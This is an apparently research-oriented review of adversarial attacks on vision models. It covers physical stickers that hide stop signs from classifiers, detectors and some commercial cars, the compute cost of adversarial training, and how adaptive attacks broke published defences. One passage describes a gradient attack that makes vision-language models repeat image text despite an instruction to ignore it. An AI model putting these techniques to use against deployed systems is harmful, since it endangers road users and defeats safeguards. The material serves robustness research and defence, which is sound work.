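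They tested the printed results on two small networks they had trained themselves. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, distinguishes 17 American signs and had 91% accuracy on its test images. GTSRB-CNN was trained on German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German stop signs, and had 95.7% accuracy. In the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by tests, they fixed a smartphone to a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign and drove straight towards it at up to 20 miles per hour. They classified every tenth frame.

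| Network | Change to the stop sign | Wrong label wanted | Stationary success | Drive-by success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Poster covering the sign | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | Stickers shaped like graffiti | Speed limit 45 | 66.67% | – |
| LISA-CNN | Black and white blocks | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| GTSRB-CNN | Black and white blocks | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

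The 100% success rate for the black and white blocks on LISA-CNN means that the attack worked at all 15 positions tested, in some cases narrowly. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the network gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. Eykholt and colleagues also cropped every image to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they repeated the test with less exact, partly random crops, the success rate averaged 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. Most of the remaining images got another wrong label.

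The method also worked beyond small sign classifiers. A sticker on a microwave oven made Inception v3 classify the oven as a phone in nine of ten positions, and a sticker on a coffee mug made it classify the mug as a cash machine in ten of fourteen.

### The objection that cars move

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) at the University of Illinois doubted that adversarial examples threatened cars. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, they argued that a moving camera captures a sign from many distances and angles, while a perturbation works from only some of them. They reasoned that if the car took a majority vote over the frames, a few errors would not matter.

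In one study, researchers attacked YOLO, an object detector that predicts boxes and labels from a grid laid over the image. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At the shorter distance, YOLO detected 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those altered with an iterative attack. At the longer distance, it detected 28% and 27%. The researchers also stuck larger prints, still smaller than a full-size sign, to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The altered signs rarely caused errors, and the clearest case was a sign that YOLO labelled a sports ball in two frames.

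The printed test gave weaker support than the paper's title suggests. At 1.5 metres YOLO missed most of the clean signs too, so the perturbation had few detections left to prevent. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack also targeted parts of YOLO's output unrelated to stop signs. Most importantly, they computed each perturbation for a single image, without averaging over distances. They asked in the same paper whether adversarial examples could be made to work under most viewing conditions. Later that year, Athalye's turtle provided such an example for classifiers.

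The second objection, which was harder to dismiss, came from Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two ready-made detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' own images and videos. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions of the image and then classifies each. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

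Lu and colleagues attributed this to how Eykholt and colleagues had prepared their images. Cropping a sign closely and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and slant, so the network receives nearly the same image each time. A detector has to find the sign first, and its boxes are often slightly off, which shifts the pattern. It also uses more pixels and the sign's surroundings. Lu and colleagues saw no particular threat in an attack on a network that only classifies cropped signs, because no car needs one. They said that nobody had yet shown a physical object that misled a detector, but they did not claim that detectors were immune.

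Several replies followed within months. The RP2 group's *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (December 2017) reported that stickers kept YOLO from detecting a stop sign until the camera was close. The same stickers hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in many frames, although the group had not used that detector to compute them. The note's evidence was a few pictures and one short video. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reported that stickers from a more developed version of the attack hid the sign from YOLO in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. It also conceded part of the objection, stating that the original RP2 perturbations were not enough to fool detectors. In *ShapeShifter* (2018), altered signs misled Faster R-CNN in drive-by tests.

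Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), three of the four objectors, also changed their position in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They computed one pattern from frames of 12 videos of a camera approaching stop signs. A tiny change hid the sign in a single digital image, but a pattern had to change the sign considerably to work across a whole video. They printed three such patterns and drove past them. Two misled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third, much more extreme, hid the sign throughout one video, though they thought poor contrast with a tree behind it might have helped.

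Attacks on classifiers did not carry over to detectors, as the objectors had said, but the objectors were wrong to suspect that detectors might be safe. The attacks that succeeded against detectors used visible changes instead of the near-invisible ones with which the research area began. *ShapeShifter* describes its perturbations as "overt" and expects people to notice them, though probably not to mistake the sign for anything else. A budget of 8/255 is of little use in describing such an attack, because the attacker's limit is how much change passers-by will tolerate.

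### Cars on sale

Commercial systems are harder to attack because their makers keep the networks secret. Eykholt and colleagues assumed that an attacker could obtain a close approximation of the network by reverse engineering a vehicle. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found no reverse engineering method that works for commercial sign recognition in general, so they developed attacks on substitute models and relied on these transferring to the commercial systems.

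Earlier tests on cars each used a single model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed-limit signs made without access to the car's network. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes experiments in which markings on the road led Tesla's Autopilot to follow a fake lane into oncoming traffic. Such successes show that the tested product was vulnerable at the time, but not whether others were.

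In a study presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wang and colleagues tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The cars were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers did not identify which. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs; one recognised both.

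Wang and colleagues rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign, including the version of RP2 for detectors. They computed each attack on two substitute detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed the results as stickers. They drove each car towards the signs at 5 miles per hour on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. They tried each of the 30 combinations of three attacks, two substitutes and five car-and-sign pairings three times.

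Only two of the 30 combinations ever worked. RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and an attack called SIB computed on YOLO v5 both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three attempts. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic models in the original papers. One of the three attacks, FTE, had earlier succeeded against an unidentified commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

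Both successes were against the car that recognised both kinds of sign, and neither attack stopped it from detecting a speed-limit sign. Success against one product, or one of its functions, is therefore a poor guide to success against others. Failure is also uncertain evidence, because three failed attempts cannot rule out an attack that works one time in five, and a more determined attacker could rent the car and adjust the stickers until they worked.

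Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it includes all the sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four.

### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues also found that some cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars responded as if the sign were still there, and cleared it from memory only after passing the spot. Lu's group and Eykholt's had both expected a car to combine results from several frames by majority vote, but a car with this kind of memory needs to recognise the sign only once, for a second or less.

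This makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. To hide a sign, the attack must work at every moment until the car has passed. A fake sign needs to be convincing only once. If an attack succeeds with probability p in each of m stretches of road, and the stretches are independent, the chances are

hiding: pᵐ  faking: 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 0.5 and five stretches, an attacker would hide a real sign 3.1% of the time and make the car accept a false one 96.9% of the time. A test that averages over all frames would give a success rate of 50% for both attacks.

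They applied a more detailed version of this formula to attacks on academic detectors whose weights the attacker knew. Averaged over distances up to 30 metres, RP2 hid the sign in 56.8% of frames, but its estimated success against a car with memory was only 6.6%. RP2 worked nearly every time beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, so the car would notice the sign as it got closer. The corresponding figures for SIB were 87.1% and 45.1%.

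The formula probably overstates the difference, because stretches of road are not independent. A sticker that works at 20 metres in a given light is more likely to work at 15. Memory also does not explain which car the stickers misled, since the car that failed to detect the stop sign had memory and the only car without it resisted every attack. Differences between the cars' networks and the substitutes may matter more, but nobody outside the companies can check this because the systems are closed.

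Fake signs may deserve more attention than hidden ones. In the same analysis, SIB's attack for faking a stop sign had an estimated success rate of 64.2% on networks other than those used to compute it, compared with 12.4% for hiding one. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, so it is not known whether these cars would accept a fake sign.

### Demonstrations and attacks in the wild

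Researchers carried out all of these attacks using signs and objects they had prepared, and Wang and colleagues reported their two successful attacks to the manufacturer. The tests measure what an attack can do, but not how many people would want to carry one out.

Attacks on road signs with adversarial stickers will probably be rare. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that such a sticker takes far more effort and expertise than putting a bag over a stop sign, covering it with a picture of another sign or knocking it down. Wind can also blow signs down, and some junctions that should have a sign never had one. Designers must therefore make self-driving cars safe when a sign is missing for any reason. On this view, making a network robust to small perturbations could even do more harm than good if it then recognises ordinary signs less well.

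A bag over a road sign hides it from everybody, so other drivers will notice and somebody will remove it. Eykholt's stickers look like common vandalism, and people still read the sign correctly. An attacker who wants only machines to fail, and to keep failing for weeks, therefore has a reason to prefer stickers.

The same quality would keep such an attack out of the records. Sign recognition also fails on unaltered signs, so an engineer who finds that a car missed a sign with graffiti on it has no particular reason to suspect the graffiti. To confirm an attack, someone would have to keep the camera footage, examine the sign and test whether the car recognises it with the stickers removed. Because crashes are usually investigated, a short list of known incidents is reasonable evidence against frequent attacks with serious, visible consequences, but it is poor evidence against occasional attacks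 that cause a missed sign and no crash. It is also a poor guide to the future, because the number of attempts depends on how many vehicles act on what their cameras detect without a driver to correct them.

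## Training experiments: what it costs to defend by generating attacks

In adversarial training, a network's developers attack it while it learns. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, count this method among the few defences that still worked after other researchers had broken a series of them. It requires a new attack on every training image in every pass through the data, so most of the computation goes into generating attacks.

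A training experiment measures how much robust accuracy a network gains from a given amount of computation spent generating attacks during training, on one dataset, at one perturbation budget and against one set of attacks.

### A minimum over a maximum

Mądry and colleagues put the goal of adversarial training in one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, δ for the perturbation, L for the loss, and E for the average over images x with correct labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of finding weights that keep this worst-case loss low. Without the inner maximum, the formula describes ordinary training.

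A classifier with two inputs shows how adversarial training changes what a network learns. Suppose that images of a class have a first input of 0.3 and a second of 0.02, so the score for the class is 0.3w₁ + 0.02w₂. Ordinary training raises both weights, since both inputs add to the score. An attacker who can change each input by up to ε = 0.03 can reduce the score to 0.27w₁ − 0.01w₂. The second input now lowers the score for the correct class, so adversarial training reduces its weight to zero. Ilyas and colleagues call this kind of input a useful feature that is not robust.

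Each iteration of adversarial training starts with a PGD attack, usually of 7 or 10 steps, on a batch of training images while the weights stay fixed. The program then uses the attacked images and their correct labels to compute the gradient for the weights, and updates the weights once.

Each training update changes the network's weights slightly, so the defender has to run the attack again for the next batch. The defender cannot generate the adversarial examples once and store them, because examples made for earlier weights are only transfer attacks on the current network.

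The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds here, since the function max(0, z) has a kink and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

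Training for robustness lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Robustness also required larger networks. Very small networks that could learn to classify ordinary images gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD. A larger network also needs more computation for every attack step.

### Counting the cost

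A forward pass, back-propagating the error and computing the weight gradient each take roughly one unit of computation. An ordinary update does all three and takes 3 units, while an attack step skips the weight gradient and takes 2. An update preceded by ten attack steps therefore takes 20 + 3 = 23 units, or 7.7 times as much as an ordinary one, and the attack accounts for 87% of that computation. The ratio is 5.7 with seven steps and 1.7 with one.

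Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give a ratio of nine for ten steps. They count 27 units instead of 23 because they use the TRADES loss, which compares the network's outputs on the attacked and clean images to balance robustness against clean accuracy. The attack needs an extra forward pass on the clean image, which adds 1 unit, and the final update processes two images instead of one, which adds 3.

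Measured times are a little higher than the simple count predicts, evidently because GPUs do not perform every unit equally fast. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network on two GPUs. Ordinary training took 1.2 hours, training with one attack step took 2.9 hours (2.3 times as long), and training with seven steps took 9.1 hours (7.4 times as long). For a different network, Shafahi and colleagues needed 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 minutes with seven steps (6.9 times as long).

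Adding GPUs shortens training time but doesn't reduce the total computation. Goodwin and colleagues cut the seven-step run from 9.1 hours to 3.0 by using eight GPUs instead of two. On larger datasets, only groups that could afford enough hardware could run the experiment. According to Shafahi and colleagues, earlier groups had used 53 and 128 GPUs for adversarial training on ImageNet.

### Reusing gradients

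Shafahi and colleagues noticed that ordinary training already performs most of the computation needed for an attack step. Propagating the error one layer further, to the pixels, adds very little.

However, a single backward pass gives only one attack step, which is too few. "Free" training therefore uses each batch m times in a row. Each time, the program computes the gradients for the weights and the perturbation in one backward pass and updates both together. The perturbation builds up over the m repeats and then serves as the starting point for the next batch. The program makes 1/m as many passes through the dataset to keep the total work constant.

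With each batch repeated eight times (m = 8), the CIFAR-10 network trained in 785 minutes and reached 46.33% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD with ten restarts at a budget of 8/255. Seven-step PGD training reached 45.53% on the same test but had slightly higher clean accuracy, at 87.25% compared with 85.96%. With m = 2, robust accuracy was only 33.41%, so the additional repeats were necessary. However, a network that sees the same batch many times in a row learns less from the rest of the data. On ImageNet, the method took two days on four GPUs and reached 40% accuracy under PGD.

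### One step from a random start

The form of adversarial training that needs the least computation uses the fast gradient sign method, with one attack step per image. Researchers had largely given it up because the resulting networks failed against PGD. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) made it work by starting from a random point within the perturbation budget, as PGD does, and taking a step of 10/255, slightly longer than the budget of 8/255. On one consumer graphics card, this gave 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 6 minutes, compared with reported times of 10 hours for free training and 80 hours for PGD training.

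Most of that gain came from changes other than the single step. Wong and colleagues also borrowed two techniques from competitions in fast training: a learning rate that rises and then falls, and lower-precision arithmetic. When they gave the other methods the same techniques, seven-step PGD and free training each reached 45% in about 17 minutes, so the single step was nearly three times as fast, not a hundred times. The 80-hour run had also used a different network.

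Single-step training was also not quite as good when the other methods had longer to train. PGD training with the fast techniques reached 50.69% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, while the best single-step result was 46.06% in 12 minutes. Users who need only 45% can save time with one step, but those who want the highest robust accuracy still have a reason to use seven steps.

Wong and colleagues tested whether single-step training makes small MNIST networks robust or merely hard to attack with PGD, in which case a better attack could succeed. They used exact verification, which can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes an image's label. At a budget of 0.1, they proved 96.8% of the images safe for the single-step network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. This is stronger evidence than any attack provides, but the method was too slow for larger networks, including those for CIFAR-10.

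### Catastrophic overfitting

These CIFAR-10 results from Wong and colleagues show that the random start works only with a suitable step size. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Start of the perturbation | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
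| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Two of the four networks had no robustness, although their clean accuracy looked normal. Wong and colleagues call this failure catastrophic overfitting. During training, accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images.

They attribute it to a lack of variety in the attacks. A step of 8/255 from zero moves nearly every pixel value by exactly the full budget, and a step of 16/255 does the same from any starting point after clipping. The network learns to withstand these extreme perturbations but doesn't train on the ones in between. In the earlier example of two pixel values, several small steps raised the curved loss far more than one large step did. A network can do well in single-step training by curving its loss in this way, but an attacker who takes small steps can still produce the larger rise.

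The training loss doesn't show when robust accuracy collapses, because it is computed on the same single-step attack used for training. Wong and colleagues proposed periodically running PGD on a small batch and stopping training when accuracy against it drops sharply. This partly fixed the two failed settings, which reached robust accuracies of 38.86% and 40.38%.

Later methods try to prevent the collapse, and their results depend on the perturbation budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares several of them on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. It measures accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard test made up of four attacks. At 8/255, the single-step method N-FGSM reached 22.68%, close to the 23.78% of ten-step PGD training. At 32/255, N-FGSM collapsed to zero, while PGD training kept 4.13%. Adding AAER, a penalty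 designed to prevent the collapse, raised the single-step result to 3.46%.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a guard that monitors training to a fast method that collapses in about half of its runs. With the guard, it reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and none of four runs collapsed. If the guard did nothing, this would happen about one time in sixteen, so it probably helps. Four runs are too few to show that it always works, since a method that fails a quarter of the time would also get through four runs about a third of the time. The only better result in the paper's comparison comes from multi-step training, which takes several times as much computation.

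### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Single-step methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues tested how far robust accuracy rises when the defender uses much more computation. They trained CNNs of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, with ten attack steps per image at a budget of 8/255. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used generative models to produce up to 100 million new ones per dataset. They also varied the quality of these images, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is zero when synthetic images match real ones statistically.

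They fitted a formula for the loss under attack to networks trained on images from their best generator, and then used images from three other sources to estimate the effect of image quality. For images of perfect quality the formula is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but slowly. Doubling the number of images reduces the second term by about 15%. The constant 0.48 remains however much anyone spends.

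Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with 6 × N × D for a language model. The attack steps account for a factor of nine of the difference. The rest comes from convolution, which applies each weight at an average of about 145 positions in the image, if the count of 27 passes is right.

According to the formula, the previous record holder had used too large a network and too few images. With the same amount of computing, a network less than a third of the size reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point higher. The best network had 366 million weights and took over 10²¹ operations to train. It reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

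The best run needed about 5 billion attack steps, ten for each of the 500 million training examples listed in the appendix by Bartoldson and colleagues. They say that the network trained on 300 million unique synthetic images, many of which it saw twice. Another of their networks trained only on synthetic images and saw each one once, which corresponds to 3 billion steps.

| Training run on CIFAR-10 | Attack steps in training | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Test |
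|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, single step | 0.75 million | 45% | PGD, 50 steps |
| Mądry and colleagues, seven steps | 72 million | 45.8% | PGD, 20 steps |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, synthetic images only | 3 billion | 71.7% | AutoAttack |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, best network | 5 billion | 73.71% | AutoAttack |

The later networks were also much larger and were trained on thousands of times as many different images, so the table does not isolate the effect of extra attack steps.

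### A limit near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a line that converts loss (L) into robust accuracy, 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. The loss constant of 0.48 corresponds to about 90%, the accuracy they predict for unlimited computing and perfect synthetic images. For one of their best image generators, their loss formula gives a constant of about 0.56, which corresponds to a limit of about 84%. Coming close to 90% would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs.

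This prediction extrapolates the formula about a billion times beyond the largest run, so the exact limit is uncertain. The slow improvement within the tested range is much better established.

To find out why a limit might exist, three members of the research group looked at the 2,629 test images that the best network misclassified under attack. They recognised about 64% of these images on average. If they had also recognised every image the network got right, their accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

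The group classed 727 of the images as invalid because the original label no longer fitted. In some, the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition. In others, it had turned the object into something else, so that both the network and most of the people identified, for example, an image labelled "horse" as a dog. A change of 8/255 can therefore invalidate the label of a 32 by 32 image. Attacks on a robust network have to alter features that people also use.

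The study is small, and the participants all knew the dataset and belonged to the team whose prediction they were testing. They also made mistakes on the clean versions, so the attack did not cause all their errors. The two figures may both be close to 90% partly by luck, because one comes from a fitted curve and the other from attacks aimed at a network, not at people. The invalid images are more convincing evidence, since anyone can look at them. Because of these images, a network could get a perfect score on this test only by giving labels that people would consider wrong.

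### The best results so far

It is uncertain whether 73.71% is still the record on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary networks, lists robust accuracies of 27% to 64% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so it leaves out the network of Bartoldson and colleagues and can't be used to confirm the record.

For ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, *VanillaBench* reports robust accuracies from 26% to 64%. One of the strongest entries is a Swin-L transformer with 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. These figures are not directly comparable with those for CIFAR-10, because the budget is half as large, which makes the task easier, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, which makes it harder. Robust networks are also still less accurate on clean images, by 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 where *VanillaBench* could compare them with ordinary networks of the same architecture.

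### Ordinary data and computing after training

Defenders could avoid generating attacks if large amounts of ordinary training data made networks robust. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks included coloured geometric masks, added objects, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of about 3.2 percentage points in the attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a drop of 13.4 points. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the 3.2-point drop partly reflects model size.

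Selecting the training data carefully seemed to matter more than having more of it. Attacks succeeded 10.3% of the time against the best model, DINOv2-G, and models trained on about 155 times as much data came close to that rate but did not match it. None of the attacks used gradients or kept to a perturbation budget, so the results cannot be compared with robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They also give no reason to expect that ordinary data alone would protect a network against PGD.

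Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50, a CNN, on images with geometric masks. This made it more robust to masks of other shapes, but not to masks in new colours. Adversarial training in general likewise protects best against attacks similar to those used in training.

A defender can also use more computing power after training, by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A CNN classifier cannot do this because it produces its answer in one forward pass. The evidence therefore comes from vision-language models. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning did little to defend one such model, InternVL 3.5, until they had adversarially trained the part that processes images.

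In another experiment, McDonald and colleagues instructed the models in writing to ignore text in the image, while using a PGD attack to try to make them repeat it. The attacker's loss, which is higher when the attack is further from success, rose from 12.4 to 21.1 in the model with the most adversarial training. It barely changed in a model with less, and in the model with none the attack succeeded despite the instruction. Each figure is an average of only two runs. They conclude that extra computing at this stage mainly helps models that are already robust, so it supplements adversarial training rather than replacing it.

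### What cheaper attack steps would buy

A consumer graphics card can now train a model to 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in minutes, so computing power was not the main obstacle to reaching that level. It matters more at the highest robust accuracies, and the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much.

Their attacks take 21 of the 27 units in each training iteration. If hardware eliminated those 21 units, the same budget would allow 4.5 times as much training. According to the formula, with the constants for their best image generator, using the increase for a larger network and more images would shrink the first two terms of the loss by about 16% and raise the best network's robust accuracy by only about 1.6 percentage points.

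Attack steps that need less computation would help more with the research itself. The whole study by Bartoldson and colleagues took over 10²² operations, several times as many as training its best network, because it included hundreds of training runs. Groups without large clusters cannot repeat such work, but cutting the computation by a factor of 4.5 would let them repeat some of it.

The study's larger gains came from better images. With perfect synthetic images, the predicted limit rises from about 84% to 90%. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images from the test, the best network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49% without further training.

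## Re-testing defences: why one attack is not enough

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack might still lower it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

Computing a network's true robust accuracy is impractical for networks of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Some defences come with a mathematical proof that a certain share of images is safe, and this share is a lower bound on the true value. For one MNIST network at a budget of 0.3, the proof covers 93.32% of the test images and the best attacks leave 93.96%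 correctly classified, so the true value lies between the two. The gap is far wider for most networks, because proofs often underestimate robustness significantly.

When attacks find different weaknesses, testers can lower the upper bound on robust accuracy by counting an image as robust only if it withstands every attack. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 4 out of ten and another on images 4 to 7. Each attack alone gives an upper bound of 60%, but only three images withstand both, so the combined bound is 30%.

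### The record of broken defences

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on the probabilities that another network outputs. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), they later tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and evaded all ten with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

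Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the nine methods relied on hiding gradients. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the re-test did not refute their claims.

By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included their own adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen of these defences from three leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below the published claim.

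| Re-test | Defences examined | Defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2016 | 1 | 1 |
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | 10 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 6 completely, 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13 |

Tramèr and colleagues chose their defences before knowing the results, but they picked them to illustrate different ideas, so these counts do not give a failure rate for all defences. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about the whole field in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, writing that later tests showed most defences without proofs to be flawed, often using standard attacks that already existed when the defence appeared.

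### How hidden gradients stop an attack

Gradient masking means that a network has adversarial examples but its gradients don't help an attacker find them. Thermometer encoding, for example, is one of the seven defences that relied on it. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills with ones as the value rises, like a thermometer. With ten levels, position k is 1 if the value is above k/10, so 0.62 becomes 1111110000.

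Changing the pixel from 0.62 to 0.61 doesn't change the code. The slope of the loss with respect to the pixel is therefore zero, so PGD has no direction to move in. But lowering the pixel from 0.62 to 0.59, a change of 0.03 that a budget of 0.031 allows, changes the code to 1111100000. The network then receives a different input, so its answer may change.

Athalye and colleagues got past the encoding with a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation:

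1. They ran the forward pass through the real encoding, so the scores and the loss were exact.
2. They back-propagated the error through the network as far as the encoded positions, which works normally.
3. At the encoding, they replaced each sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth ramp, max(x − k/10, 0), limited to 1. For a pixel value of 0.62, the ramp has a slope of 1 at the first six positions and 0 at the rest.
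4. They used the resulting gradient for an ordinary PGD step and repeated the process.

The approximate gradient is slightly wrong. In the example it adds up the effects of six positions, although only the sixth can change within the budget. It still points in a useful direction often enough, and the attack makes up for the errors by taking more steps.

The paper that proposed thermometer encoding tested it with an attack similar to PGD, adapted to the encoding, and reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, which the new attack reduced to 0%. The paper also claimed 80% accuracy when the encoding was combined with adversarial training, but the new attack reduced this to 30%. An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept about 47%, so the encoding had made adversarial training less effective. The network with the encoding had trained only on weak attacks and had not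 learned to resist strong ones.

The same replacement works for many defences that process the image before classifying it. If the processing leaves the image nearly unchanged, as JPEG compression does, the attacker can ignore it on the backward pass.

Other defences hide gradients with randomness. One ImageNet defence randomly resized each image and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. Its designers dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation, the averaging method behind the printed turtle, to reduce its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. A third group of defences runs a network many times in a row before classifying the image, which makes the gradients vanish or explode.

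Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is masking gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

The thermometer paper contained one of these signs. Adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. But the absence of all five signs does not prove that a defence is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case of masking.

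### What an adaptive attack involves

Tramèr and colleagues describe their failed attacks as well as their successful ones. One of the thirteen defences they targeted was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the loss jumps between many small plateaus. The gradient describes only the plateau the image is on.

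They first tried PGD with 400 steps, compared with at most 40 in the original evaluation. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. After plotting the loss around some clean images and seeing the plateaus, they designed an attack that averages the gradient over 20,000 random points near the current image. A hundred steps of this attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

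Another target was a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks whether the class scores change unusually. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that PGD pushes the network's confidence far above normal, while attacks that look for the smallest perturbation stop so close to a decision boundary that noise changes the predicted class. Both effects make an attack detectable, so they used PGD to match the scores of a real image from another class. The detector that used one type of noise caught 17% of these adversarial examples, and it caught none when the attack also averaged over the noise.

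Some defences had simpler weaknesses. One computed log(exp(y)) at the end of the network, which mathematically equals y but produces unstable gradients on a computer. The attack broke this defence by removing the step. All thirteen attacks used known techniques, but no single strategy would have worked on every defence.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, looked for a test that needs no such tuning and could serve as a minimum for every new defence. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

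- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss takes 100 steps. It starts with a large step size and halves it when progress stalls, going back to the best image found so far.
- Auto-PGD with a margin loss runs 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes, or 900 in all.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a class boundary, much as DeepFool does. It also runs 100 iterations for each of nine classes.
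- The Square Attack uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

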